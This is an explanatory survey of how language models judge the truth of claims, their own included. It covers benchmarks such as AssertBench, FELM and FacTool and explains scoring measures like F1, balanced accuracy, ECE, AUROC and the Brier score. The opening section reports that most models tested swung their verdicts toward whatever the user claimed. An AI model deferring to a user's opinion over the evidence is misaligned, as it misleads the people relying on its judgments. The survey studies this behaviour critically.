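Unlike the prompts described so far, users' messages often suggest a verdict. A user might write "I'm sure it was Liskov", or tell the model that it must be wrong. In *AssertBench*, Lee and Chowdhary (2025) tested how much such remarks matter, using 2,000 true statements from FEVEROUS, a later relative of the FEVER dataset. They presented each statement three times, with the user claiming to know that it was correct, claiming to know that it was incorrect, or saying they didn't know. The model had to explain its view, agree or disagree with the user, and give a confidence score. The statements were not the models' own, so this is indirect evidence about self-assessment.

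Most of the seven models moved towards the user's opinion. Compared with the neutral wording, for example, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini rose by over 35% when the user called the statement correct and fell by nearly 30% when the user called it incorrect. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku became more accurate in both cases. Part of the effect could come from the format. "Agree" means "true" in one prompt and "false" in the other, so a model that tends to write "agree" would look as though it were giving in to the user.

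Six of the seven models kept the same verdict under both kinds of pressure more often for statements they had misjudged under the neutral wording than for statements they had judged correctly, so consistency was not a sign of accuracy. Because every statement was true, a model that accepted everything would also have appeared perfectly consistent, and the test can't show how often a model gives up a correct rejection when the user insists that a false claim is true.

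Confidence under the neutral wording partly predicted which verdicts would change. For o3-mini, it averaged about 89% on statements where the model later kept its verdict and 71% on those where it switched. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet the difference was only 3 points, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more confident about the verdicts it later changed.

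## How is a test of self-assessment set up and scored?

A fixed set of labelled answers tests self-assessment only for the model that wrote them. ChatGPT wrote the answers in FELM, so any other model that judges them is checking another model's work. This applies even to the newer models that OpenAI now offers under the name ChatGPT. The ChatGPT judge in FELM's tests was gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, from March 2023.

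Chen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have found so few of the errors in FELM because they were its own, and a model typically finds its own errors harder to catch. GPT-4 found five times as many, but it was also the stronger model, so FELM can't separate the two explanations. A better design has several models answer the same questions and then has each model judge all the answers. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) does this with five answering models and five judges.

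### New answers and new labels

Testing a new model means collecting new answers and labelling the claims in them. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* had five models each answer 500 biography prompts and 400 prompts about science and geography, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare every claim with the Wikipedia article on its subject. Automatic labels like these need checking. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia. The researchers read those 20 and changed 15 of the labels.

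That left 83 supported claims, 12 that the evidence couldn't settle and only five false ones. With five false claims, a judge's error recall can only be a multiple of 20%, so one lucky verdict raises it by 20 percentage points. Better models make fewer false claims, so testing them takes more claims. At DeepSeek Flash's error rate, it would take almost 2,600 settled claims to find 147 false ones, the number in FELM's world-knowledge part. Checking that many by hand would cost about $19,000 at the Japanese dataset's price of $7.50 per claim. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but the results might not apply to ordinary questions.

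### What else has to stay the same

Researchers have to decide which version of the model to test, what text it sees when it judges, what unit of text it judges and whether it may search for evidence.

The version of a model matters because its knowledge changes with further training. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of three open models from different stages of training. Each version answered quiz and biomedical questions and was scored on its confidence in its own answers. The researchers then looked separately at questions that one version answered correctly and another answered incorrectly. A confidence estimate based only on a question's difficulty would be the same for both answers, and so would be wrong about one of them.

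One method uses the probability of the model's most likely answer as its confidence. This method scored 0.886 with the model Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method trained on the versions of the model under test scored 0.890. On the questions where the versions differed, the first method scored 0.760 and the second scored 0.825. The gap was much smaller across all questions because successive versions know mostly the same facts.

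Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on whose message the answer appears in. The wording of the confidence request affects it too. Meyer and colleagues kept 99 trivia answers from each of two models fixed and asked for confidence in three ways: the original request, a paraphrase, and a version that asked for the probability of being wrong. If a user trusted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, switching from the original request to one of the others would change the decision for 4% to 9% of the answers.

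The choice of unit, claim or sentence, changes how hard the test is. In the biographies that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, since one false claim makes the whole sentence false. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, the best method scored 0.80 on claims and 0.68 on sentences. Part of this gap may come from opinions, which the researchers removed from the list of claims but not from the sentences.

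A closed-book test must not give the judge a search engine or the annotators' links, because the test would then measure how well the judge uses evidence.

### Scoring yes-or-no verdicts

Chen and colleagues report that ChatGPT's plain verdicts on FELM's world-knowledge segments, without reasoning or evidence, had an error precision of 27.6% and an error recall of 5.4%. Those percentages correspond to 29 flags, 8 of them right:

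| | Flagged by ChatGPT | Accepted by ChatGPT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False segments | 8 | 139 | 147 |
| True segments | 21 | 364 | 385 |
| Total | 29 | 503 | 532 |

All the usual scores for yes-or-no verdicts come from this table:

error precision = right flags ÷ all flags = 8 ÷ 29 = 27.6%

error recall = right flags ÷ all false segments = 8 ÷ 147 = 5.4%

F1 = 2 × right flags ÷ (all flags + all false segments) = 16 ÷ 176 = 9.1%

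accuracy = right verdicts ÷ all segments = (8 + 364) ÷ 532 = 69.9%

balanced accuracy = ½ × (8 ÷ 147 + 364 ÷ 385) = 50.0%

Either precision or recall is easy to raise if the other is allowed to fall. A judge that flags only one segment, and is right about it, has 100% precision. ChatGPT came close to this in one setting on FELM's science segments, where all its flags were correct but it caught only 2 of 101 errors. A judge that flags every segment has 100% recall. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is low if either is low.

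We can compare the models with two judges that don't read the segments at all, one that never flags anything and one that flags everything:

| Judge | Flags | Right flags | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 | 8 | 69.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 | 52 | 40 | 77.6% | 40.2% | 62.0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 72.4% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Flags everything | 532 | 147 | 27.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% |

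A judge that flags nothing is more accurate than ChatGPT because most segments are true. ChatGPT's flags were no better than random. It flagged 29 segments, and 8 of them were false, the same number expected on average among 29 segments chosen at random.

F1 has the opposite problem, because it can favor a judge that flags too much. The judge that flags everything has a higher F1 than GPT-4, even though three-quarters of GPT-4's flags were right and a user would learn nothing from a page with every sentence marked. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that a judge that can't tell errors from correct items gets its highest expected F1 by flagging everything, however rare the errors are.

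They also show that a judge with well-calibrated probabilities maximizes F1 by flagging every item whose probability of being an error is at least half the maximum F1. If its maximum F1 is 40%, it should flag every claim with at least a 20% chance of being false, and four out of five claims at that threshold would be true. Tuning a judge for F1 can therefore produce many more false alarms than a user would want.

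F1 also depends on how common errors are. Of FELM's 184 world-knowledge answers, 85 contain an error, so flagging every answer gives an F1 of 63.2%. A model with an F1 of 50% would fall well short of that baseline, even though the same score would beat flagging everything when segments are scored instead of whole answers.

The score also depends on which verdict we count as a success. If we score ChatGPT on finding true segments instead of false ones, its F1 rises from 9.1% to 82.0%, even though its verdicts are the same. Accepting every segment as true would give 84.0%. The two ways of scoring are easy to confuse in FELM, because its table of statistics calls the correct segments "positive", while its precision and recall treat the errors as the positives.

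Balanced accuracy is the best single number because a judge that ignores the segments scores 50% on average. But it doesn't show what share of the judge's flags are correct. Suppose a judge catches 90% of errors and accepts 90% of true claims, for a balanced accuracy of 90%. If only 2% of claims are false, about 85% of its flags will be wrong. A reader also needs error precision and error recall, preferably with the counts behind them.

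### Scoring confidence

When a judge gives a confidence score instead of a verdict, researchers can measure discrimination, which is whether true claims get higher scores than false ones, and calibration, which is whether the scores match the actual share of true claims.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. Take every possible pair of one true and one false claim:

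AUROC = (pairs where the true claim scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every true claim scores above every false one. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC is the same as balanced accuracy. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that AUROC does not change if a judge adds the same amount to all its scores, or rescales them in any other way that preserves their order, because only the order counts. A judge can therefore have a high AUROC while being far too confident about everything. AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, and a judge may do worse than that average at the threshold a user has chosen.

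Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, the share of correct predictions at that level is p. A test rarely has enough claims at each exact level to check this, so researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and calculate the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over bins of (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share of true claims in bin − average confidence in bin|

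The best possible ECE is 0. ECE doesn't show whether the judge is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the share of true claims in each bin against the average confidence. ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

The third common measure, the Brier score, needs no bins. It is the average squared distance between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

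Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) prefer the Brier score to ECE in one respect. A judge can get an ECE near zero by always giving the overall share of correct answers as its probability, whereas the Brier score is lowest only when the probabilities are right. On FELM's world-knowledge segments, a judge that always gave 0.724, the share of correct segments, would have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.200.

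Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also checked the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None included calibration results, although OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did.

### Calibrated but uninformative

Imagine two judges that score the same ten claims, seven of them true:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in each of the 7 true claims | 0.7 | 0.9 |
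| Confidence in each of the 3 false claims | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| ECE (ten bins) | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.20 |

Judge A rates every claim at 0.7, and 70% of the claims are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. But because its scores are all the same, no adjustment could make them useful for finding the false claims. Judge B is much too confident about the false claims, which it rates at 0.8, but its scores separate them perfectly from the true ones. With a few labelled examples, a user could learn that 0.8 from this judge means "false".

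ECE also depends on the choice of bins. In this example, using four bins instead of ten puts 0.8 and 0.9 in the same bin and lowers Judge B's ECE from 0.31 to 0.17.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes the two judges. As *EpiCaR* (2026) notes, it can be split into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Here the calibration error is like ECE but with squared gaps. Resolution measures how far the share of true claims at each confidence level differs from the overall share. Uncertainty is the share of true claims times the share of false ones, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both judges. Judge A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21. Judge B's score is close to that, at 0.199 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.199, because its good discrimination roughly offsets its bad calibration.

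Something close to Judge A occurs in practice. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions and used the probability of its answers as confidence. It then applied Platt scaling, which adjusts the scores using a simple curve fitted to labelled examples. The ECE fell from 0.046 to 0.013, an excellent result. But the AUROC was 0.532 before the adjustment and 0.495 after it, so the scores were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

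DeepSeek Flash had the opposite problem in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. The researchers asked it in a second call how likely each of its answers was to be correct, and its estimates had an AUROC of 0.920. But the estimates averaged 77.6%, while 90.9% of the answers were correct, and their Brier score was 0.132. Assigning 90.9% to every answer would have scored 0.083, so by the Brier score alone, DeepSeek Flash would have looked worse than a method that used no information about individual answers.

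*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* gives a more extreme example of scores that can rank claims but can't be used as probabilities. One of its methods applies PageRank, a formula for ranking the nodes of a network, to a network that links each claim to the sampled answers supporting it. PageRank had the best AUROC of all the claim-level methods in two of ten comparisons, but its ECE was always above 0.6. The scores of all the nodes add up to 1, so each claim scores close to zero, even though most of the claims are true.

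### Withholding doubtful claims

A system can use confidence scores to decide which claims to show. In selective answering, it keeps a claim only if its confidence is above a threshold and withholds the rest. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = claims kept ÷ all claims

accuracy of kept claims = true claims kept ÷ claims kept

With a threshold of 0.85, Judge B would withhold the three false claims and show the seven true ones, giving 70% coverage and 100% accuracy. Judge A could only show all ten claims or none.

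In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, withholding the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%, but more than half of the withheld claims were true. Of every 100 claims, about 72 were true. The 50 that remained included about 45 true ones, so the system withheld about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. A reader who wants a few reliable facts about a person may not mind this loss, but someone who needs a complete account will.

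Researchers often plot the error rate of the kept claims against coverage, the share of claims kept, and report the area under this curve (AURC), where lower is better. In the trivia test by Abbasli and colleagues, Llama's AURC was 0.523 before and after Platt scaling, because the scaling did not improve the ranking of claims. The best method, which uses a language model to compare claims, had an AURC of 0.400 despite an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.242.

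Calibration is still useful for choosing the threshold. If the scores are well calibrated, a user who withholds everything below 0.9 can expect at least 90% of the remaining claims to be true. If they aren't, the user has to try several thresholds on labelled claims to find a suitable one, and may have to repeat this for every new model or prompt.

Most benchmarks don't reward a model for withholding an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work showing that benchmarks usually give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. Developers who train models to do well on such benchmarks therefore train them to answer even when their answer is probably wrong.

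## How well do models find the errors in their own claims?

In 2023, ChatGPT missed nearly all the errors in its own answers about the world. Chen and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 for plain verdicts on FELM's world-knowledge segments. ChatGPT caught 8 of the 147 false segments, and GPT-4 caught 40. Both models date from March 2023, so their scores don't describe current models.

### FELM's results

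Three judges assessed both whole segments and the atomic claims within them. They gave their verdicts either immediately or after reasoning. The table shows the world-knowledge results when the judges were given no evidence. The counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| Judge and method | Flags | Errors caught (of 147) | Error precision | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
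| ChatGPT, segments | 29 | 8 | 27.6% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| ChatGPT, segments, reasoning first | 6 | 2 | 33.3% | 2.6% | 50.2% |
| ChatGPT, claims | 59 | 19 | 32.2% | 18.4% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT, claims, reasoning first | 46 | 13 | 28.3% | 13.5% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4, segments | 52 | 40 | 76.9% | 40.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4, segments, reasoning first | 68 | 54 | 79.4% | 50.2% | 66.5% |
| GPT-4, claims | 62 | 41 | 66.1% | 39.2% | 61.2% |
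| GPT-4, claims, reasoning first | 95 | 64 | 67.4% | 52.9% | 67.7% |
| Vicuna-33B, segments | 361 | 107 | 29.6% | 42.1% | 53.4% |
| Vicuna-33B, segments, reasoning first | 205 | 60 | 29.3% | 34.1% | 51.6% |
| Vicuna-33B, claims | 411 | 125 | 30.4% | 44.8% | 55.3% |
| Vicuna-33B, claims, reasoning first | 101 | 33 | 32.7% | 26.6% | 52.4% |

Vicuna had a higher F1 than GPT-4 when neither reasoned first, but its F1 mostly reflected how often it flagged segments as false. It flagged 361 of the 532 segments, and 107 of those were false, compared with about 100 if it had picked 361 at random. Flagging every segment would give an F1 of 43.3%, slightly more than Vicuna's 42.1%. Vicuna's balanced accuracy is a better guide to its ability, and at 53.4% it is close to chance. When Vicuna reasoned first, it flagged far fewer segments and its F1 fell to 34.1%, but about 30% of its flags were still right.

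GPT-4 was the only judge clearly better than chance. When it reasoned before answering, it caught 54 errors instead of 40, while its false alarms rose only from 12 to 14. When it reasoned about each claim separately, it caught 64 errors, but its false alarms rose to 31 because one rejected claim is enough to flag a whole segment. Even then, it missed more than half of the errors. With 147 false segments, chance could move an error recall of 27% by about 7 percentage points either way, so it could also explain the smaller differences in the table.

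ChatGPT also caught more errors when it judged claims rather than segments directly, 19 instead of 8, but its false alarms rose from 21 to 40. Reasoning first reduced the number of segments it flagged from 29 to 6 when it judged segments directly, and from 59 to 46 when it judged claims. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 gained from reasoning because it reasons better than ChatGPT.

Some users only want to know whether an answer contains any error. Judging segment by segment, GPT-4 identified 31 of the 85 world-knowledge answers that contained errors when it gave plain verdicts, and 41 when it reasoned first. Chen and colleagues tried 24 combinations of judge, unit and method, including some with evidence. None had a higher F1 on whole answers than the 63.2% a judge would get by flagging every answer. The closest combination used Vicuna as the judge and got 61.7%. GPT-4's flags were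 still useful, since 41 of the 50 answers it flagged after reasoning contained an error.

Accuracy also varied by subject. When GPT-4 reasoned first, its balanced accuracy was 77.7% on FELM's reasoning problems, 66.5% on world knowledge and 57.1% on science.

### The self-checks in FacTool

ChatGPT did somewhat better when researchers asked it about one claim at a time. *FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) compared its evidence-based checker with ChatGPT and GPT-4, both without tools, on the 233 claims in FacTool-QA, 56 of them false. In these "self-checks", each model had to look for an error, explain it and try to correct it before giving a verdict. The prompts included either three worked examples or none.

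The published F1 scores measure success at finding true claims, so they aren't comparable with FELM's scores for finding errors. But the published recall and precision reveal how many false claims each judge caught:

| Judge | False claims caught (of 56) | True claims rejected (of 177) | F1 for true claims | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, no examples | 16 (29%) | 17 | 84.9% | 59.5% |
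| ChatGPT, three examples | 18 (32%) | 33 | 80.2% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 30 (54%) | 27 | 85.0% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 34 (61%) | 25 | 86.6% | 73.3% |
| FacTool with ChatGPT | 43 (77%) | 47 | 81.3% | 75.1% |
| FacTool with GPT-4 | 45 (80%) | 26 | 89.1% | 82.8% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 86.3% | 50.0% |

FacTool running on ChatGPT was better at finding errors than ChatGPT checking itself without examples, missing 13 of the 56 false claims compared with 40. Chern and colleagues conclude that the self-check outperformed FacTool, because its F1 was 84.9% compared with 81.3%. But a judge that accepted every claim would also have had a higher F1 than three of the four self-checks.

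The same version of ChatGPT caught 29% of the false claims here and 5% of the false segments in FELM. Both sets of questions drew on Quora and TruthfulQA, so the difference may come partly from how ChatGPT was asked. In FELM, it had to pick the errors out of a whole answer and, when giving a plain verdict, could reply only with numbers. But the claims also differ, and the 29% is based on only 56 false claims, so chance could move it by about 12 points either way.

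Errors in references were much harder to catch. Chern and colleagues also had ChatGPT write short literature reviews and checked each cited paper's title, year and authors. Of 186 references, 153 were wrong in some way. Given three worked examples, ChatGPT accepted 140 of the 153 as correct and GPT-4 accepted 96. FacTool, which looked up each title in Google Scholar, accepted none of the 153.

### Accepting true claims and rejecting false ones

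A model can catch many errors just by rejecting most claims, so it helps to report its success on true and false claims separately. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) does this with two scores. Self-Known is the share of supported claims that a model accepts when it judges its own text. Self-Unknown is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects, which is the same as error recall, so a high score is good despite the name.

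In one study, researchers took the 183 ChatGPT biographies that people had labelled for FActScore and asked ChatGPT about their claims in three ways. One claim was that the actor Lanny Flaherty is an American.

1. In direct asking, ChatGPT saw the claim and had to say whether it was true or false.
2. In question-answering, GPT-4 Turbo first turned the claim into a question, "What nationality is Lanny Flaherty?", and an answer, "American". ChatGPT then had to say whether the proposed answer was true or false.
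3. The last version added a third option, "None of the above".

Direct asking and question-answering gave similar results. When Tu and colleagues added "None of the above" as a third option, ChatGPT stopped accepting many of the supported claims, especially those from late in a biography, but hardly changed its judgments of unsupported claims. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign of uncertainty that the two-option version misses. They prefer the three-option version because a model that has learned a fact should not choose the extra option.

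However, the change made ChatGPT worse at finding errors. It rejected more true claims and caught almost no additional false ones. It is also unclear what "None of the above" means when an answer is either true or false, and a model may choose it for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

#### Early and late claims

Tu and colleagues tested whether models judge late claims less accurately than early ones. They grouped sentences by relative position, so the third sentence of six is 50% of the way through. In ChatGPT's biographies, the share of unsupported claims rose towards the end, as Min and colleagues had found.

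The researchers then had six newer models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus, write biographies. An automatic checker labelled the claims in 100 biographies per model, and each model judged its own claims using the three-option version. The biographies were again most accurate at the beginning. But for several of these models, Self-Known and Self-Unknown changed little from beginning to end, even though the number of unsupported claims grew.

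Tu and colleagues think that late errors are partly caused by earlier ones. If so, models should reject the late errors more often when asked about them separately, as GPT-4 did with John P. Hale's law school. The steady Self-Unknown score gives no evidence of this. In the two Mistral models, the share of unsupported claims also stayed nearly constant while their number rose, so the increase came mostly from the models writing more claims towards the end.

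Even the strongest models averaged only about 50% on Self-Known, meaning they rejected about half of their own true claims. In FELM, by contrast, GPT-4 accepted 97% of the true world-knowledge segments. The two tests used different texts, but they also used different prompts, and the prompt can apparently have a large effect on how much a model rejects.

The models also differed in whose biographies they wrote. Tu and colleagues discarded 42% of Claude 3 Opus's replies because they contained no real biography, usually because the model judged that it had too little information, but only 0.4% of the replies from Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B. Claude was therefore judging claims about only the people it had described, a smaller group than Mixtral's, which included nearly everyone on the list.

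#### A formula for factuality

Tu and colleagues also propose a formula for estimating how much of a text is true from the two scores alone. With SK for Self-Known and SU for Self-Unknown, it is:

factuality = (1 − SU) ÷ (2 − SU − SK)

To see where it comes from, let σ be the share of claims that are true. The model accepts a share SK of the true claims and a share 1 − SU of the false ones, so it accepts SK × σ + (1 − SU) × (1 − σ) of all claims. Tu and colleagues assume that the model isn't overconfident, and that its confidence in its text equals the share of the text that is true. In effect, they assume that it accepts as many claims as are true:

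σ = SK × σ + (1 − SU) × (1 − σ)

Moving the true claims to one side gives:

σ × (1 − SK) = (1 − σ) × (1 − SU)

The left side is the share of all claims that are true but rejected, and the right side is the share that are false but accepted. The formula therefore works only if the model makes these two mistakes equally often. Suppose 60 of a biography's 100 claims are true, and the model rejects 12 true claims and accepts 12 false ones. Then SK is 80%, SU is 70%, and the formula gives 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, which is the correct share of true claims.

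FELM's judges were far from this balance. About 72% of the world-knowledge segments are correct, but the formula would give a different answer for each judge:

| Judge, plain verdicts on segments | True segments rejected | False segments accepted | Factuality by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21 | 139 | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 12 | 107 | 96% |
| Vicuna-33B | 254 | 40 | 29% |

Only ChatGPT judged its own text here, but its estimate is no better than GPT-4's. The formula gives a high estimate of accuracy when a judge rarely flags errors.

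The formula also fails for a perfect judge, because when SK and SU are both 100% it becomes 0 ÷ 0, which is undefined. A perfect judge makes no mistakes of either kind, so the two kinds are balanced however much of the text is true. Almost perfect judges get absurd results. The formula gives a true share of 100% if a model accepts every true claim but misses a single false one, and 0% if it catches every false claim but rejects a single true one.

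For ChatGPT's biographies, the estimates nevertheless came close to the human labels at every position. With "None of the above" among the options, ChatGPT must have accepted about as many claims as were true, though not necessarily the true ones. In a text that is 60% true, a judge that accepts 60% of the claims at random has an SK of 60% and an SU of 40%, and the formula again gives exactly 60%.

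Tu and colleagues also report that higher Self-Unknown scores go with lower factuality. A model that is unsure about a subject may write more errors and also reject more claims of every kind. That would produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that a model which recognises its errors writes less accurately.

### Newer models and other methods

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares ways of scoring the claims of five models from 2024 and 2025. The models wrote biographies and passages about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Stated confidence, the method closest to asking a model outright, shows the model the original question and one claim and has it choose among six phrases, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The main alternative measures agreement, as SelfCheckGPT does, by averaging how strongly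 ten new answers to the same question support the claim.

The table gives the AUROC for each method, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

| Model | Stated confidence, biographies | Stated confidence, science and geography | Agreement, biographies | Agreement, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.23) | 0.79 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.17) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 (0.23) | 0.58 (0.28) | 0.76 (0.12) | 0.67 (0.16) |
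| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 (0.17) | 0.65 (0.14) | 0.77 (0.10) | 0.72 (0.14) |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 (0.09) | 0.63 (0.11) | 0.72 (0.15) | 0.70 (0.17) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 (0.12) | 0.63 (0.06) | 0.79 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.17) |

Every model's stated confidence was better than chance at telling true claims from false ones, but not by much. For a random pair of one true and one false claim from Gemini 2.5 Pro's biographies, stated confidence would be higher for the true one only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half (an AUROC of about 0.59). Agreement between answers ranked the claims better than stated confidence in all ten comparisons, but it was not always better calibrated. Llama 4's stated confidence about science and geography had a calibration error of only 0.06, but its AUROC was 0.63, so it was of limited use for picking out the false claims.

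The larger models were worse at judging the claims in the biographies they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below Gemini 2.5 Flash, and GPT-4o below GPT-4o mini. One possible reason is that a stronger model makes fewer obvious errors, so the ones that remain are harder to catch. That could explain the GPT-4o result, since GPT-4o got 79% of its biography claims right compared with 65% for the mini version, but not the Gemini result, since those two models were almost equally accurate.

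The comparison also tested turning each claim into a question and checking whether the model's answers agree. This method did poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.65. The researchers found that single claims often make bad questions. For the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor, the question might be what her profession was. She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so a model can give different answers that are all correct. A question about a full sentence listing her professions has one complete answer, and the method usually worked better on sentences.

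Comparing a claim with new answers takes a lot of compute, but ten new answers are more than necessary. Most of the improvement came from going from one to three, and adding more than five made almost no further difference.

Setting a useful threshold was harder. For Llama 4, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for true claims and tested it on other claims. On science and geography, the best methods scored 0.84. About 73% of the claims were true, so accepting every claim would have scored about 0.85. A user who tuned the threshold this way would withhold almost no claims.

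GPT-4o relabelled a sample of the claims and agreed with Gemini 2.5 Flash's labels on 89% to 92% of them. The science and geography questions covered the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles, so the models might do worse on obscure subjects.

### What evidence adds

Chen and colleagues also gave FELM's judges the links that the annotators had used, or text from the linked pages. When GPT-4 judged segments without reasoning first, it caught 40 errors with no evidence, 53 with links and 59 with text. Reasoning first achieved most of this gain without any evidence, raising the count from 40 to 54.

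GPT-4 missed 88 of the 147 errors even when it was given text from the pages on which the labels were based. It may not always have received the relevant passage, because the researchers divided each page into chunks of 512 tokens and supplied only the chunk whose words best matched the query. GPT-4 also had to answer without reasoning first.

The other two judges gained less from the same text. ChatGPT caught 29 errors instead of 8, but its false alarms rose from 21 to 54. Vicuna flagged 436 of the 532 segments and had a balanced accuracy of 49.8%. All three judges had the same pages, so these differences reflect how well each could read a passage, compare it with a claim and avoid flagging too much.

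#### Readers and writers

A model can be good at checking facts that it could not have supplied itself. In *Language Models Hallucinate, but May Excel at Fact Verification*, Guan, Dodge and colleagues (2023) asked several models to write five sentences about subjects from Wikipedia. Annotators could confirm 37% of the sentences by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model slightly older than ChatGPT, but only 10% of those by FLAN-T5, a much smaller open model from Google.

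The researchers then had models judge claims from three existing datasets, with and without ten short passages from Wikipedia. The claims in FM2 come from a game in which players try to mislead each other, and those in BoolQ-FV come from questions that people typed into a search engine. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Judge | FEVER, without → with evidence | BoolQ-FV, without → with evidence | FM2, without → with evidence |
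|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.0 → 92.8 | 73.1 → 87.3 | 66.7 → 79.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.8 → 91.7 | 65.6 → 81.7 | 57.3 → 77.5 |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.4 → 93.8 | 56.0 → 85.5 | 59.5 → 82.0 |
| Accepts everything | 51.7 | 70.6 | 49.4 |

Without evidence, ChatGPT judged claims best on all three datasets. With evidence, FLAN-T5 overtook it on FEVER and FM2. On BoolQ-FV, FLAN-T5 without evidence did worse than accepting every claim would have, and adding evidence passages raised its accuracy by almost 30 points. FLAN-T5 had stored much less knowledge than ChatGPT, but it could identify whether a passage supported a claim.

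FLAN-T5 was also the strictest judge of the sentences that models had written. Annotators had marked 413 of the 568 sentences as false or without evidence. Given Wikipedia passages, FLAN-T5 rejected 92% of those 413, ChatGPT 68% and GPT-3.5 43%. But FLAN-T5 also accepted fewer of the confirmed sentences, 72% compared with 90% for ChatGPT and 95% for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 had written about a quarter of the sentences, so its result partly reflects how well it judges its own claims when given evidence.

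To see how much the judges relied on what they read, Guan and colleagues changed the evidence for the FEVER claims:

| Evidence | ChatGPT | FLAN-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 74.4% |
| The correct passage | 94.4% | 93.3% |
| Ten random passages | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| One false sentence that contradicts the right verdict | 24.0% | 9.4% |
| The false sentence and the correct passage | 58.9% | 48.1% |

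ChatGPT judged 82% of the claims correctly from memory, but only 61.5% when the prompt also contained ten irrelevant passages.

Given the false sentence as evidence, a judge that only compared texts would get every claim wrong. FLAN-T5 got nearly every claim wrong, while ChatGPT got 24% right, presumably because it sometimes relied on its stored knowledge instead of the text. An evidence-based verdict therefore depends on both the evidence and the model's stored knowledge, in proportions that vary by model.

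A judge can also find the right evidence and then misread it. Chern and colleagues describe how FacTool, running on ChatGPT, checked the claim that the modern fortune cookie was invented in the United States. According to the search results, most people credit Makoto Hagiwara, who served the cookies in San Francisco. ChatGPT repeated this but still rejected the claim. Evidence is also harder to find for some kinds of claims. In tests by Guan and colleagues, the search found the relevant passage for 58% of claims whose key detail was a person, but only 43% of those whose key detail was a number.

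Giving a model evidence while it writes can also make its self-assessment look worse. Tu and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro passages from Wikipedia while it wrote biographies, which made the biographies more accurate. When it later judged the claims from memory, it accepted fewer of the true ones than it did in biographies written without passages, probably because it had copied facts it didn't know. A company that gives its chatbot a search engine but has it check its answers from memory would probably have the same problem.

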